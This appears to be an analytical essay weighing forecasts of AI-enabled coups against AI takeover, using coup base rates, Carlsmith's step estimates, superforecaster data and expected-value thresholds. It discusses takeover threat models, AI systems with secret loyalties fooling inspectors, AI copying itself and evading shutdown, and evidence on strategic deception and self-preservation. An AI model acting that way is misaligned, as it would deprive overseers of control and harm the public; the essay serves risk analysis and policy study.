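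The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

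Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions suited these rules, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Both rules rely on precedent, but they give very different forecasts for a rapidly improving technology. The superforecasters may have erred on AI by giving too much weight to the precedent of slow change and too little to AI's own recent history, so their mistake doesn't show that precedent is useless.

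Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how high they thought the long-term risks were. It therefore didn't show whose forecasts for 2100 to believe, which the organisers had hoped it would.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks exchanging arguments with 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

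The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their estimates.

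Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. In the researchers' example of a fairly good crux, a worried person puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the probability of some reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, the person's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results must average 25%, because a person who expected their estimate to rise on average should raise it now.

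One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would report that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

The two groups agreed more than one would expect from their headline forecasts. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median worried participant put it at 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future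 was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

Both groups started from precedent, so their disagreement was not a contest between the outside view and the inside view. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, though it also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Each starting point puts the burden of proof on the other side, so the sceptics would ask for a demonstration that AI is dangerous, and the worried group would ask why people would fare better than the mammoths did.

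The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

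The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had put the chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027 at 7%. Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September.

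Todd blames two errors for the slow forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also expected scores to rise by a steady number of points, but low scores tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both errors were about which trend to extend. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected them and was forecasting more accurately.

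Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On a fifth, a test of hacking ability, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that reasons step by step about how AI could speed up its own development, erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, so it counts as a success for reasoning from mechanisms. But it is only one scenario, and the grading did not cover the dramatic part, in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence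 within a year.

### From faster progress to higher risk

A rough formula shows which part of a risk estimate these errors affect:

$$P(\text{takeover by 2035})=P(\text{capable AI by 2035})\times P(\text{takeover by 2035}\mid \text{capable AI by 2035})$$

Suppose a sceptic gives the first factor 10% and the second 1%, which multiply to 0.1%. After seeing how badly people underestimated AI, the sceptic raises the first factor to 40%, and the product rises to 0.4%. If an estimate for an AI-enabled coup depends on equally capable AI, it needs the same correction, so both estimates quadruple and their ratio stays the same.

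The correction is smaller for a distant date. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so raising that to 100% would multiply their 0.12% estimate by only about 1.1. Fast progress might still affect their estimate if it convinced them that AI dominance would follow powerful AI much sooner than the centuries they expected.

No result so far tests the second factor, the chance of a takeover or coup once the AI exists. There is a reason not to assume that people underestimate this chance too. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. So the same people can greatly underestimate what AI can do in a test and still accurately predict its effects on the world.

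### Coup forecasts can be scored

Researchers who forecast ordinary coups can check their work every year. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) estimated the risk of a coup attempt in 161 countries, using factors such as the leader's time in office, the type of government, economic growth and infant mortality. Their highest estimate was 12%, for Burundi. When the risks are this low, a coup or a quiet year in one country tells us very little about the forecast's accuracy, but researchers can check whether ten countries at 10% had about one attempt between them.

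A later version of the model, published on the Predictive Heuristics website, was scored more fully on data from 2010 to 2019, when 1.2% of country-years had a coup attempt. Given one country-year with an attempt and one without, the model assigns the higher risk to the one with the attempt about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for raising an alarm, only about one alarm in 21 was followed by an attempt, which is still four times better than chance.

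Other coup forecasts have had similarly mixed results. The month before Thailand's coup in May 2014, Predictive Heuristics ranked the country fourth out of 168 for risk of an irregular change of power. Ward and Beger's model would have ranked Turkey only 26th for 2016, the year of its failed coup, and Gabon's 2019 coup attempt surprised forecasters who had thought its risk low for the region. A crowd of 69 people on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* gave a final forecast of 28%, and then soldiers took power in Madagascar. Events given a 28% chance should happen about 28% of the time, so this coup doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. The political scientist Jay Ulfelder, quoted by The Monkey Cage (2012), similarly concluded from an earlier tournament on political instability that the models separated high-risk countries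 from low-risk ones well, but that none was very precise.

This is a better record than anyone has for AI takeover, but much of it doesn't apply to the coups that matter here. The score comes from comparing many countries, most of them poorer and less stable than the United States. Ward and Beger estimated that the United States had a 2% risk of a coup attempt in 2017, which they say reflects its high infant mortality for a rich country. Powell and Thyne list no attempts there from 1950 to 2016, but that doesn't show the 2% is wrong, because a country with that risk every year would go 67 years without an attempt about a quarter of the time.

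AI could also make the models' best predictors misleading. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* reports that the military's influence in government is the strongest predictor of coups, more than six times as important as the next. A country whose generals stay out of politics would look safe in such a model even after robots that obey the president had replaced its army.

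For AI takeover there is only one world to observe, and waiting does little to settle the argument. If the worried group's 20% risk were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of getting through the first 20 years without a catastrophe would be about 94%. With the sceptics' 0.12% risk, it would be almost 100%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06.

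## Turning the evidence into two credences

A forecaster has to assign each threat a probability now, decades before the outcome is known. The two probabilities are comparable only if they are for the same outcome over the same period. For example, a forecaster could estimate the probability that a few people will have seized the United States government by the end of 2046, and the probability that AI systems will have done so. This uses the middle of the three matched levels, the seizure of one state, and a period of 20 years.

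It helps to label each input by its source. A counted input comes straight from a record of past cases. An adjusted input is extrapolated from such a record to a case unlike those in it. A judged input is somebody's opinion about something that has never happened. The central values below are only illustrations.

### Power concentration: an annual rate and a multiplier

If a democracy has an annual risk $r$ of breaking down, the chance of at least one breakdown in 20 years is

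$$1-(1-r)^{20}$$

The counted rate for all democracies, about 2.2% a year, gives 36% over 20 years. Treisman's statistical model, using V-Dem's definition, gives a rate of 0.07% a year for a country as rich and long-established as the United States, or 1.4% over 20 years. Adjusting for wealth and age divides the 20-year estimate by about 26, before any adjustment for AI.

The next input is an AI multiplier, which forecasters set by judgment. It is how many times as likely AI makes a breakdown in an average year of the period. A multiplier of 3 could mean that AI makes no difference for ten years and then makes a breakdown five times as likely in each of the next ten. Forecasters should apply the multiplier to the annual rate, because applying a large one to the 20-year risk can give a probability above 100%.

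| AI multiplier | Possible reason | Annual rate | 20-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | AI systems reliably refuse illegal orders | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| 1 | AI makes no difference | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| 3 | AI helps plotters somewhat more than their opponents | 0.21% | 4.1% |
| 10 | AI helps plotters much more than their opponents | 0.7% | 13% |
| 30 | AI removes the protection that wealth and age provide | 2.1% | 35% |

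A multiplier of 30 would put the United States at about the worldwide average, so a higher one would mean that AI makes the country less safe than a typical democracy has been.

Forecasters rarely state a multiplier. One reader gave a rough guess in a comment on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a scenario in which a chief executive makes AI systems secretly loyal and becomes the real ruler. The reader doubted that subtle manipulation by such systems could make this outcome more than about ten times as likely, and thought it would still be improbable because its starting probability is so low. The reader had low confidence in this guess, which covers only one of the ways AI could help someone take power.

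With a multiplier of 3, the central estimate is 4.1%. This overstates the threat because a third of those breakdowns would have happened without AI, and because a democracy can break down without anyone gaining unchecked power. Courts, opposition parties or regional governments may keep some influence.

### Loss of control: a chain of steps

There is no annual rate of AI takeovers to start from, so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six steps by judgment, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied the results. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same six steps. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their answers as of May 2023.

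| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
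| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the last three. They thought people would probably build dangerous systems but very probably stop them. The trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is much less severe than the end of human power.

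An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Carlsmith regards the last step as largely a question of ethics. That step isn't needed when estimating the probability of a seizure of power, regardless of whether the results are bad. Without it, the products are 5.4% and 0.5%, so the gap shrinks from a factor of about 25 to about 10.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give a misleading total. When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters for the overall probability directly, they gave 1%, about five times the product of their answers for the individual steps. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier steps being true, and that if they are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, each extra step lowers the total. As a check, Carlsmith shortened the argument to three steps of 65%, 35%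 and 20%, which also gives about 5%. Carlsmith acknowledges that this check is weak, because someone already used to the six-step numbers is likely to choose three-step numbers that agree with them.

For the United States by 2046, four steps are enough:

1. AI capable of seizing a state exists: 80%. This is an adjusted input, because forecasters can extrapolate it from measured progress, which has been faster than most of them expected.
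2. People deploy such a system although it is misaligned: 40%. This is judged. It lies between the products of Carlsmith's second and third steps (32%) and of the superforecasters' (52%).
3. The system seeks power and does enormous damage: 40%, judged.
4. It seizes the US government: 20%, judged. Carlsmith's 40% and the superforecasters' 5% are for disempowering all of humanity, and one state should be easier.

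Multiplied together, these give 2.6%.

The reference-class priors assume that superhuman AI has arrived, so they should be compared with the product of the three steps after the first, which is 3.2%. Freitas-Groff's two averages for human extinction within 50 years are 3.75% and 0.03%. Seizing a government is much easier than causing extinction, which suggests a higher probability here, but the shorter period suggests a lower one.

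Freitas-Groff expects the chance of a permanent loss of human power to lie between the extinction priors and the estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI will control. The averages for 2070 run from 0.03% to 26%. The multiplied estimate falls within that range, but so would almost any estimate that isn't extreme.

### Which inputs move the answers most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The lowest annual rate is 0.007%, which is Treisman's 0.00002% raised to allow a 10% chance that the true rate is 0.07%.

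| Input | Label | Central value | Range | Resulting 20-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power concentration** | | | | **4.1%** |
| Annual rate without AI | Adjusted | 0.07% | 0.007% to 0.6% | 0.4% to 30% |
| AI multiplier | Judged | 3 | 0.1 to 30 | 0.1% to 35% |
| **Loss of control** | | | | **2.6%** |
| Capable AI exists | Adjusted | 80% | 65% to 95% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| People deploy a misaligned system | Judged | 40% | 32% to 52% | 2.0% to 3.3% |
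| It seeks power and does enormous damage | Judged | 40% | 25% to 65% | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| It seizes the government | Judged | 20% | 5% to 60% | 0.6% to 7.7% |

The AI multiplier changes the estimate for power concentration most, by a factor of about 250, followed by the historical rate, by a factor of about 70. The estimate for loss of control depends far more on the final seizure than on anything else. It depends least on whether capable AI will exist, the question on which forecasters have the best data.

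The ranking of the two threats is fragile. The estimates are 4.1% for power concentration and 2.6% for loss of control, but the ranking would reverse if the AI multiplier were 1, or if the probability of the final step were 40% instead of 20%. No historical record can rule out either value.

### Whether AI multiplies the old risk or adds a new one

Using a multiplier assumes that AI changes the existing danger in every country by the same factor, so a country that was ten times safer than another before AI is still ten times safer afterwards. This is reasonable if AI mainly gives ordinary plotters better propaganda and planning, but not if robots replace the soldiers whose loyalty kept the country safe.

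The alternative is to add a new route to the old risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that machines obeying one leader replace most American soldiers by 2046, and a 50% chance that somebody then uses them to seize power. Together these contribute 10%. In the other 80% of cases, the old 20-year risk of 1.4% still applies and contributes about 1.1%, for a total of about 11%. Most of that total comes from multiplying two probabilities estimated by judgment, the method Carlsmith used to estimate the risk of AI takeover.

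If the historical rate were ten times lower, the total would fall only to about 10%. With a multiplier of 10, the same change would cut the estimate from 13% to 1.4%. The historical rate therefore matters much more if AI strengthens familiar kinds of plot than if it opens a new route.

### What forecasters have published

The best-known estimate of both threats comes from Davidson, who told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, and that AI takeover was about equally likely. Davidson called the first number "very made up".

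Davidson thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI, and that company leaders would use it to gain at least a little more power. Davidson thought it less likely that someone powerful would decide to do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into the AI, and that the plan would work. Davidson suggested about 40% for each of two such steps, which multiply to 16%, so all the other steps together would need a probability of about 63% for the total to be 10%. Davidson also wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a head of state offer separate routes to a coup.

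Davidson began the interview with the history of coups but didn't use a historical rate to arrive at the 10%. If the 10% applied to the next 20 years, it would imply that AI multiplies Treisman's 0.07% rate by about 7.5. With the 0.6% rate based on Freedom House's ratings, the 20-year risk would be 11% even without AI's effect.

Carlsmith's estimate doesn't use a base rate either, though Carlsmith mentions two outside-view worries: that very specific pictures of the future are usually wrong, and that the people Carlsmith discusses AI risk with most are unusually concerned about it. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the 5% to over 10% without publishing new numbers for the steps. Small changes to the original numbers would be enough, since raising each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46% doubles the product.

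Carlsmith also reports that the central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations come to mind. Carlsmith's low and high values for the steps give anything from about 1% to 40%. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares calls the 5% much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters' lower numbers made Carlsmith only a little more sceptical, because Carlsmith found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive.

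Newer estimates come from members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario about the chief executive. Their guesses at the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming no AI takeover happens first. They think the probability is higher if small groups also count.

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | 10% |
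| Davidson | AI takeover | None given | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Superforecasters | Same as Carlsmith | 2070 | 1% |
| AI Futures Project | A chief executive becomes dictator, if there is no AI takeover | None given | 2% to 20% |

Some of these numbers look alike but are estimates of different things. The dictator in the AI Futures Project's scenario effectively rules the world or a large part of it, which is harder to achieve than a coup in one country. The 2% to 20% is also conditional, so someone who puts AI takeover at 50% has to halve it before comparing it with Davidson's unconditional 10%.

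### A credence's level and its resilience

Someone could accept that the two credences are close and still feel that the one for power concentration has better support. The economist John Maynard Keynes used the term "weight" for this kind of support. In a chapter called "The Weight of Arguments", he pointed out that new evidence adds weight whether it makes a conclusion more or less probable, because either way it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

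Imagine two coins. You have tossed one 1,000 times and got 500 heads. The other is untested and may be bent in either direction. Your credence that the next toss will be heads is 50% for both. Then each coin lands heads ten times in a row. By Laplace's rule, your credence in another head rises to 50.5% for the tested coin and 92% for the untested one.

In 2005, the philosopher James Joyce linked weight to the resilience of a credence, meaning how little new evidence would move it. The 1,000 tosses made your credence in the tested coin far more resilient without moving it from 50%. The lack of testing didn't make the other coin less likely to land heads on its next toss. Similarly, the lack of past AI takeovers makes a 2.6% credence easier to change, but it isn't a reason to lower it.

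Keynes believed that new evidence always adds weight. Peden (2018) reports that the economist Jochen Runde and, by implication, Joyce have doubted this. For example, suppose you learn that somebody swapped the tested coin after the 900th toss. You would know more than before, but only the last 100 tosses would be evidence about the coin you have now. Similarly, if you learned that robots had replaced an army's soldiers, less of the army's record of loyalty would be evidence about its loyalty now.

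Some inputs to a calculated credence can also be much more resilient than others. Ten more quiet years in rich democracies would hardly change the 0.07% annual rate. But if the US army bought robots that obeyed the president whatever the courts decided, a forecaster might raise the AI multiplier from 3 to 30, and the 20-year risk from 4% to 35%. Similarly, if an AI system copied itself across the internet and engineers failed for months to remove it, a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the credence in loss of control from 2.6% to about 14%.

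The long record of coups therefore makes forecasts of ordinary coups resilient, but it adds much less resilience to a forecast that depends mainly on what AI will change. Keynes also thought that we can compare the weight of two arguments only in certain cases. Coup records and AI incidents are evidence about different steps, so there is no obvious scale for comparing the total evidence for each threat.

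### Where the threats overlap

Faster progress in AI should raise both credences, but progress on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, can lower the credence in loss of control while raising the credence in power concentration. The AI Futures Project's scenario of a takeover by a chief executive assumes that developers have solved alignment, since otherwise the AI wouldn't serve the executive. The project's members think such a takeover is less likely if alignment is so hard that it requires a government-led slowdown, because officials would then be watching the company closely. But if plotters wrongly believe their AI is aligned, their coup could make it easier for the AI to take over.

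Such a case could count under either threat. According to the AI Futures Project, a chief executive seizing power with loyal AI would look basically identical from outside to an AI system exploiting the chief executive before turning on them. A forecaster therefore needs a rule, such as classifying each case by who ends up in control. Suppose that one in five of the breakdowns in the worked example ends with a misaligned AI system in charge, and that the 2.6% for loss of control left these cases out. Counting them as loss of control instead lowers power concentration from 4.1% to 3.3% and raises loss of control from 2.6% to 3.4%, which reverses the ranking even though the forecast of events is the same.

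The chance that at least one of the outcomes happens also depends on how much they overlap. Davidson's two 10% credences add up to 20% only if the outcomes never happen together. If every AI takeover began with a human coup and every coup led to a takeover, the total would be 10%. Without a view about the overlap, a forecaster can say only that the total is between 10% and 20%.

Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can hide aims of their own. A company could set a million AI systems to work on fooling inspectors, whereas a misaligned system would have to work out how to do it alone and succeed on the first try. If that is correct, the first AI-enabled coups could come before AI takeover is possible.

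A coup might then make a later AI takeover less likely. As 80,000 Hours notes, a sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety. If AI systems handed power to the plotters when they could have kept it, that would also be some evidence that alignment was working. But competition between countries might continue, and the fight for sole control could make everyone more willing to take risks. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether power concentration would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall.

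However, a coup could raise the chance of AI takeover by much more than it could lower it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a coup, and a 10% chance of AI takeover if no coup happens. If a coup made AI takeover impossible, the overall chance of takeover would fall only from 10% to 9%, because 90% of the time there is no coup to prevent it. If a coup always led to AI takeover, the overall chance would rise to 19%. A forecaster who thinks coups are improbable should therefore lower their credence in AI takeover very little because a human dictator might seize power first, but may have to raise it considerably if plotters are likely to hand real power to AI systems they can't check.

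## How much evidence to require before acting

Belief and action need separate standards of evidence. A forecaster who gives power concentration a 4.1% chance and loss of control a 2.6% chance doesn't expect either to happen, but may still think it worth spending money to prevent them. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI misbehaviour in human terms, argues that it can be right to act on uncertain evidence of misalignment, but not to describe that evidence as settled. For example, a researcher can tell a minister that nobody has shown a system to be seeking power, and still advise keeping the system away from weapons.

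### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. David Hume had similarly argued in 1748 that we should believe a witness to a miracle only if it would be even more surprising for the witness to be wrong.

The saying is sound as a standard for belief, and it follows from Bayes' rule. A claim that starts at 10% probability needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach 50%. A claim that starts at 1% needs a ratio of 99, and one that starts at 0.1% needs 999.

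It is a mistake to count a claim's novelty against it twice, first in the prior and again when weighing the evidence. Suppose a critic gives a 1% prior to the hypothesis that a certain AI system seeks lasting power, because no system is known to have done so. Tests then produce evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, which should raise the critic's credence to 50%. If the critic discounts that evidence tenfold because such behavior would be unprecedented, the credence rises only to about 9%. A discount would be fair if novelty made the tests less reliable, for instance because nobody had ever tried them on a system known to seek power, but in that case the likelihood ratio should have been set below 99 from the start.

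How much evidence to require also depends on which claim is extraordinary. The claim that AI will take over within 20 years requires very strong evidence, but the claim that the chance is at least 1% requires much less, because denying it means being more than 99% sure that AI won't take over in that time. The prediction that a coup will end American democracy is also extraordinary, given how long that democracy has lasted.

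### Different standards for the two threats

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) explicitly sets different standards of evidence for the two threats. It classes power concentration as an "observable" risk that requires immediate regulation, and misaligned superintelligence as a "speculative" risk that distracts from observable ones. Its evidence for power concentration is that four companies control 90% of computing power. That is a real concern, but all four still face some checks on their power. The paper therefore compares an early step of one threat with the final outcome of the other. Its entry for misalignment, "None observed", also predates the incidents of 2026.

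Uuk, Koivula and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability.

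The ratings depend on how strict the graders are. With stricter grading, six of the eight properties would drop to or stay at "speculative", and only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. With more lenient grading, deception and the ability to act autonomously could be "highly plausible". The evidence also points against situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. These assessments concern systems available by mid-2025.

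None of the studies scored high on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues point out that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to produce evidence of that kind. For example, proving that an AI system could spread across the internet and survive every attempt to delete it would require letting it try. They conclude that regulators should not apply the same evidence threshold to risks whose structures differ so much.

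This is right about the kind of evidence to expect, but people could also use it to excuse believing things on weak evidence. If a realistic test is impossible, the tests that are possible give only a modest likelihood ratio, so credence should change only modestly. The difficulty of testing is a reason to act at a lower credence only if a mistake would be harmful enough.

### Whether a number can justify a law

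Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should explain restrictions to the people whose freedom they limit, and that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, restricting the open release of AI models would disadvantage everyone who stood to benefit from them.

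In their view, no forecaster can adequately justify an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI to a sceptic. Past cases can't justify one because none are similar enough. Theory can justify estimates for asteroids, since astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which a sceptic might trust if the forecaster had a good track record.

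But track records can't reveal exaggerated estimates of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

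People who work in forecasting reply that nobody can avoid making such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast without a number. A numerical forecast is easier to compare with other people's and to revise after new events. Governments also have to divide their budgets among dangers, and a disputed estimate of a large risk may deserve more money than a solid estimate of a tiny one. A reader commenting on the essay adds that if we can't tell how high the risk is, policies should also do more good than harm in the case where it is high.

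The reply shows that sceptics need estimates too, but not that any estimate is good enough to justify a burdensome ban to someone who rejects the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive on that point. They accept that a forecast needs less justification when a policy's stakes are lower, so their objection is mainly to burdensome restrictions.

The same objection applies to AI-enabled coups. A sceptic could reasonably reject any of the AI multipliers in the worked example, which range from 0.1 to 30. Using data from real coups for part of the calculation doesn't make the resulting estimate strong enough to justify shutting down an industry.

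Many measures against coups are easier to justify because they take no freedom from ordinary citizens. Constitutions divide power between courts, legislatures and executives, and nobody had to estimate the probability of tyranny first. A rule that military robots must refuse illegal orders restricts presidents and generals, who have no right to give such orders. This advantage depends on the measure rather than the threat. A rule that military robots must pass tests for hidden aims, which guards against loss of control, has it too, but a ban on open models to prevent coups does not.

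### The cost of a mistake

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that there is no single correct amount of evidence, even in science. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

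Rudner argued that scientists must judge whether the evidence is good enough even if they only report a probability and leave the decision to others. He reasoned that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and must have decided that the evidence for this was good enough.

That answer is correct, but reporting probabilities still has an advantage, because many people may use the same finding for different purposes. A 99% probability that a drug is harmless may be enough to continue testing it but far too low to sell it to millions. If a scientist says only that the drug is "safe", a company can't tell which standard the scientist used. Forecasters should therefore publish their probabilities and let decision-makers set the threshold for each decision.

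Rudner's argument also shows why it matters which hypothesis has to be proved. An official could require proof that a robot army is dangerous before stopping its deployment, or proof that it is safe before allowing it. If the evidence on both sides is weak, the first official allows the deployment and the second blocks it. If a wrong approval could bring down the country's government and a wrong refusal would delay deployment by a few years, the second official has the better rule, whether the worry is a general's secret backdoor or the robots' own aims.

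### A threshold for action

The size of a mistake can go straight into a formula. Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe, $L$ the loss if it happens, $e$ the share of the risk that a measure would remove, and $C$ the measure's cost. Without the measure, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, the expected loss is $(1-e)pL$, plus the cost $C$. The measure is worth taking when

$$C+(1-e)\,pL<pL \quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{C}{eL}$$

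The product $eL$ is the avoidable loss. If a $100 smoke alarm would prevent $50,000 of damage in a fire, it is worth buying when the chance of a fire is above 1 in 500.

Suppose that losing the United States government to a few people or to AI systems would be as bad as losing $30 trillion, about a year of American output. The table applies the formula to two measures against each threat, using invented costs and effects. The last column gives the central 20-year credences from the earlier worked example.

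| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Avoidable loss | Threshold | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect military AI for secret loyalties | $3 billion | 2% | $0.6 trillion | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Test AI for hidden aims and practise shutting it down | $3 billion | 2% | $0.6 trillion | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Ban armed robots permanently | $1.5 trillion | 50% | $15 trillion | 10% | 4.1% |
| End the development of more capable AI permanently | $6 trillion | 80% | $24 trillion | 25% | 2.6% |

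Both cheap measures pass easily, and both expensive ones fail. Precedent affects the result only through $p$. Once a forecaster has used the record of coups to estimate the probability of a coup, that record is not a further reason to accept a lower threshold for acting.

The case for the cheap measure against loss of control is also less sensitive to the estimates. Changing one input at a time moved the credence in loss of control between 0.6% and 7.7%, always above the 0.5% threshold. The credence in power concentration ranged from 0.1%, too low to justify even the inspections, to 35%, high enough to justify the permanent ban on armed robots.

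These results depend on how bad the loss would be as well as on the probabilities. Someone who thinks rule by a human dictator would be a third as bad as rule by AI systems would need a threshold three times as high for measures against coups.

Very large losses cause a different problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, the threshold for acting falls almost to zero and every measure meets it. But a measure might itself cause a catastrophe, so an almost infinite loss could also count against it. The formula is most useful when the losses are finite and the same losses are counted for acting and for not acting.

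### Acting now or waiting

Passing the threshold is not enough to justify an irreversible measure, because waiting might be even better. If a forecaster puts the probability of a coup at 12%, the permanent ban on armed robots passes the 10% threshold, and the expected gain from acting now is 0.12 × 15 − 1.5, or 0.3 trillion dollars.

Now suppose that two years of research would show whether engineers can build robots that reliably refuse illegal orders. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that they can't, which would raise the credence in a coup to 40%, and an 80% chance that they can, which would lower it to 5%. The two results average 12%, as they should. If the forecaster waits and supports the ban only after bad news, the expected gain is

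$$0.2\times(0.4\times 15-1.5)=0.9$$

or $0.9 trillion, three times the gain from acting now. Waiting is better here because the credence has low resilience. If no research could move it from 12%, there would be nothing to wait for.

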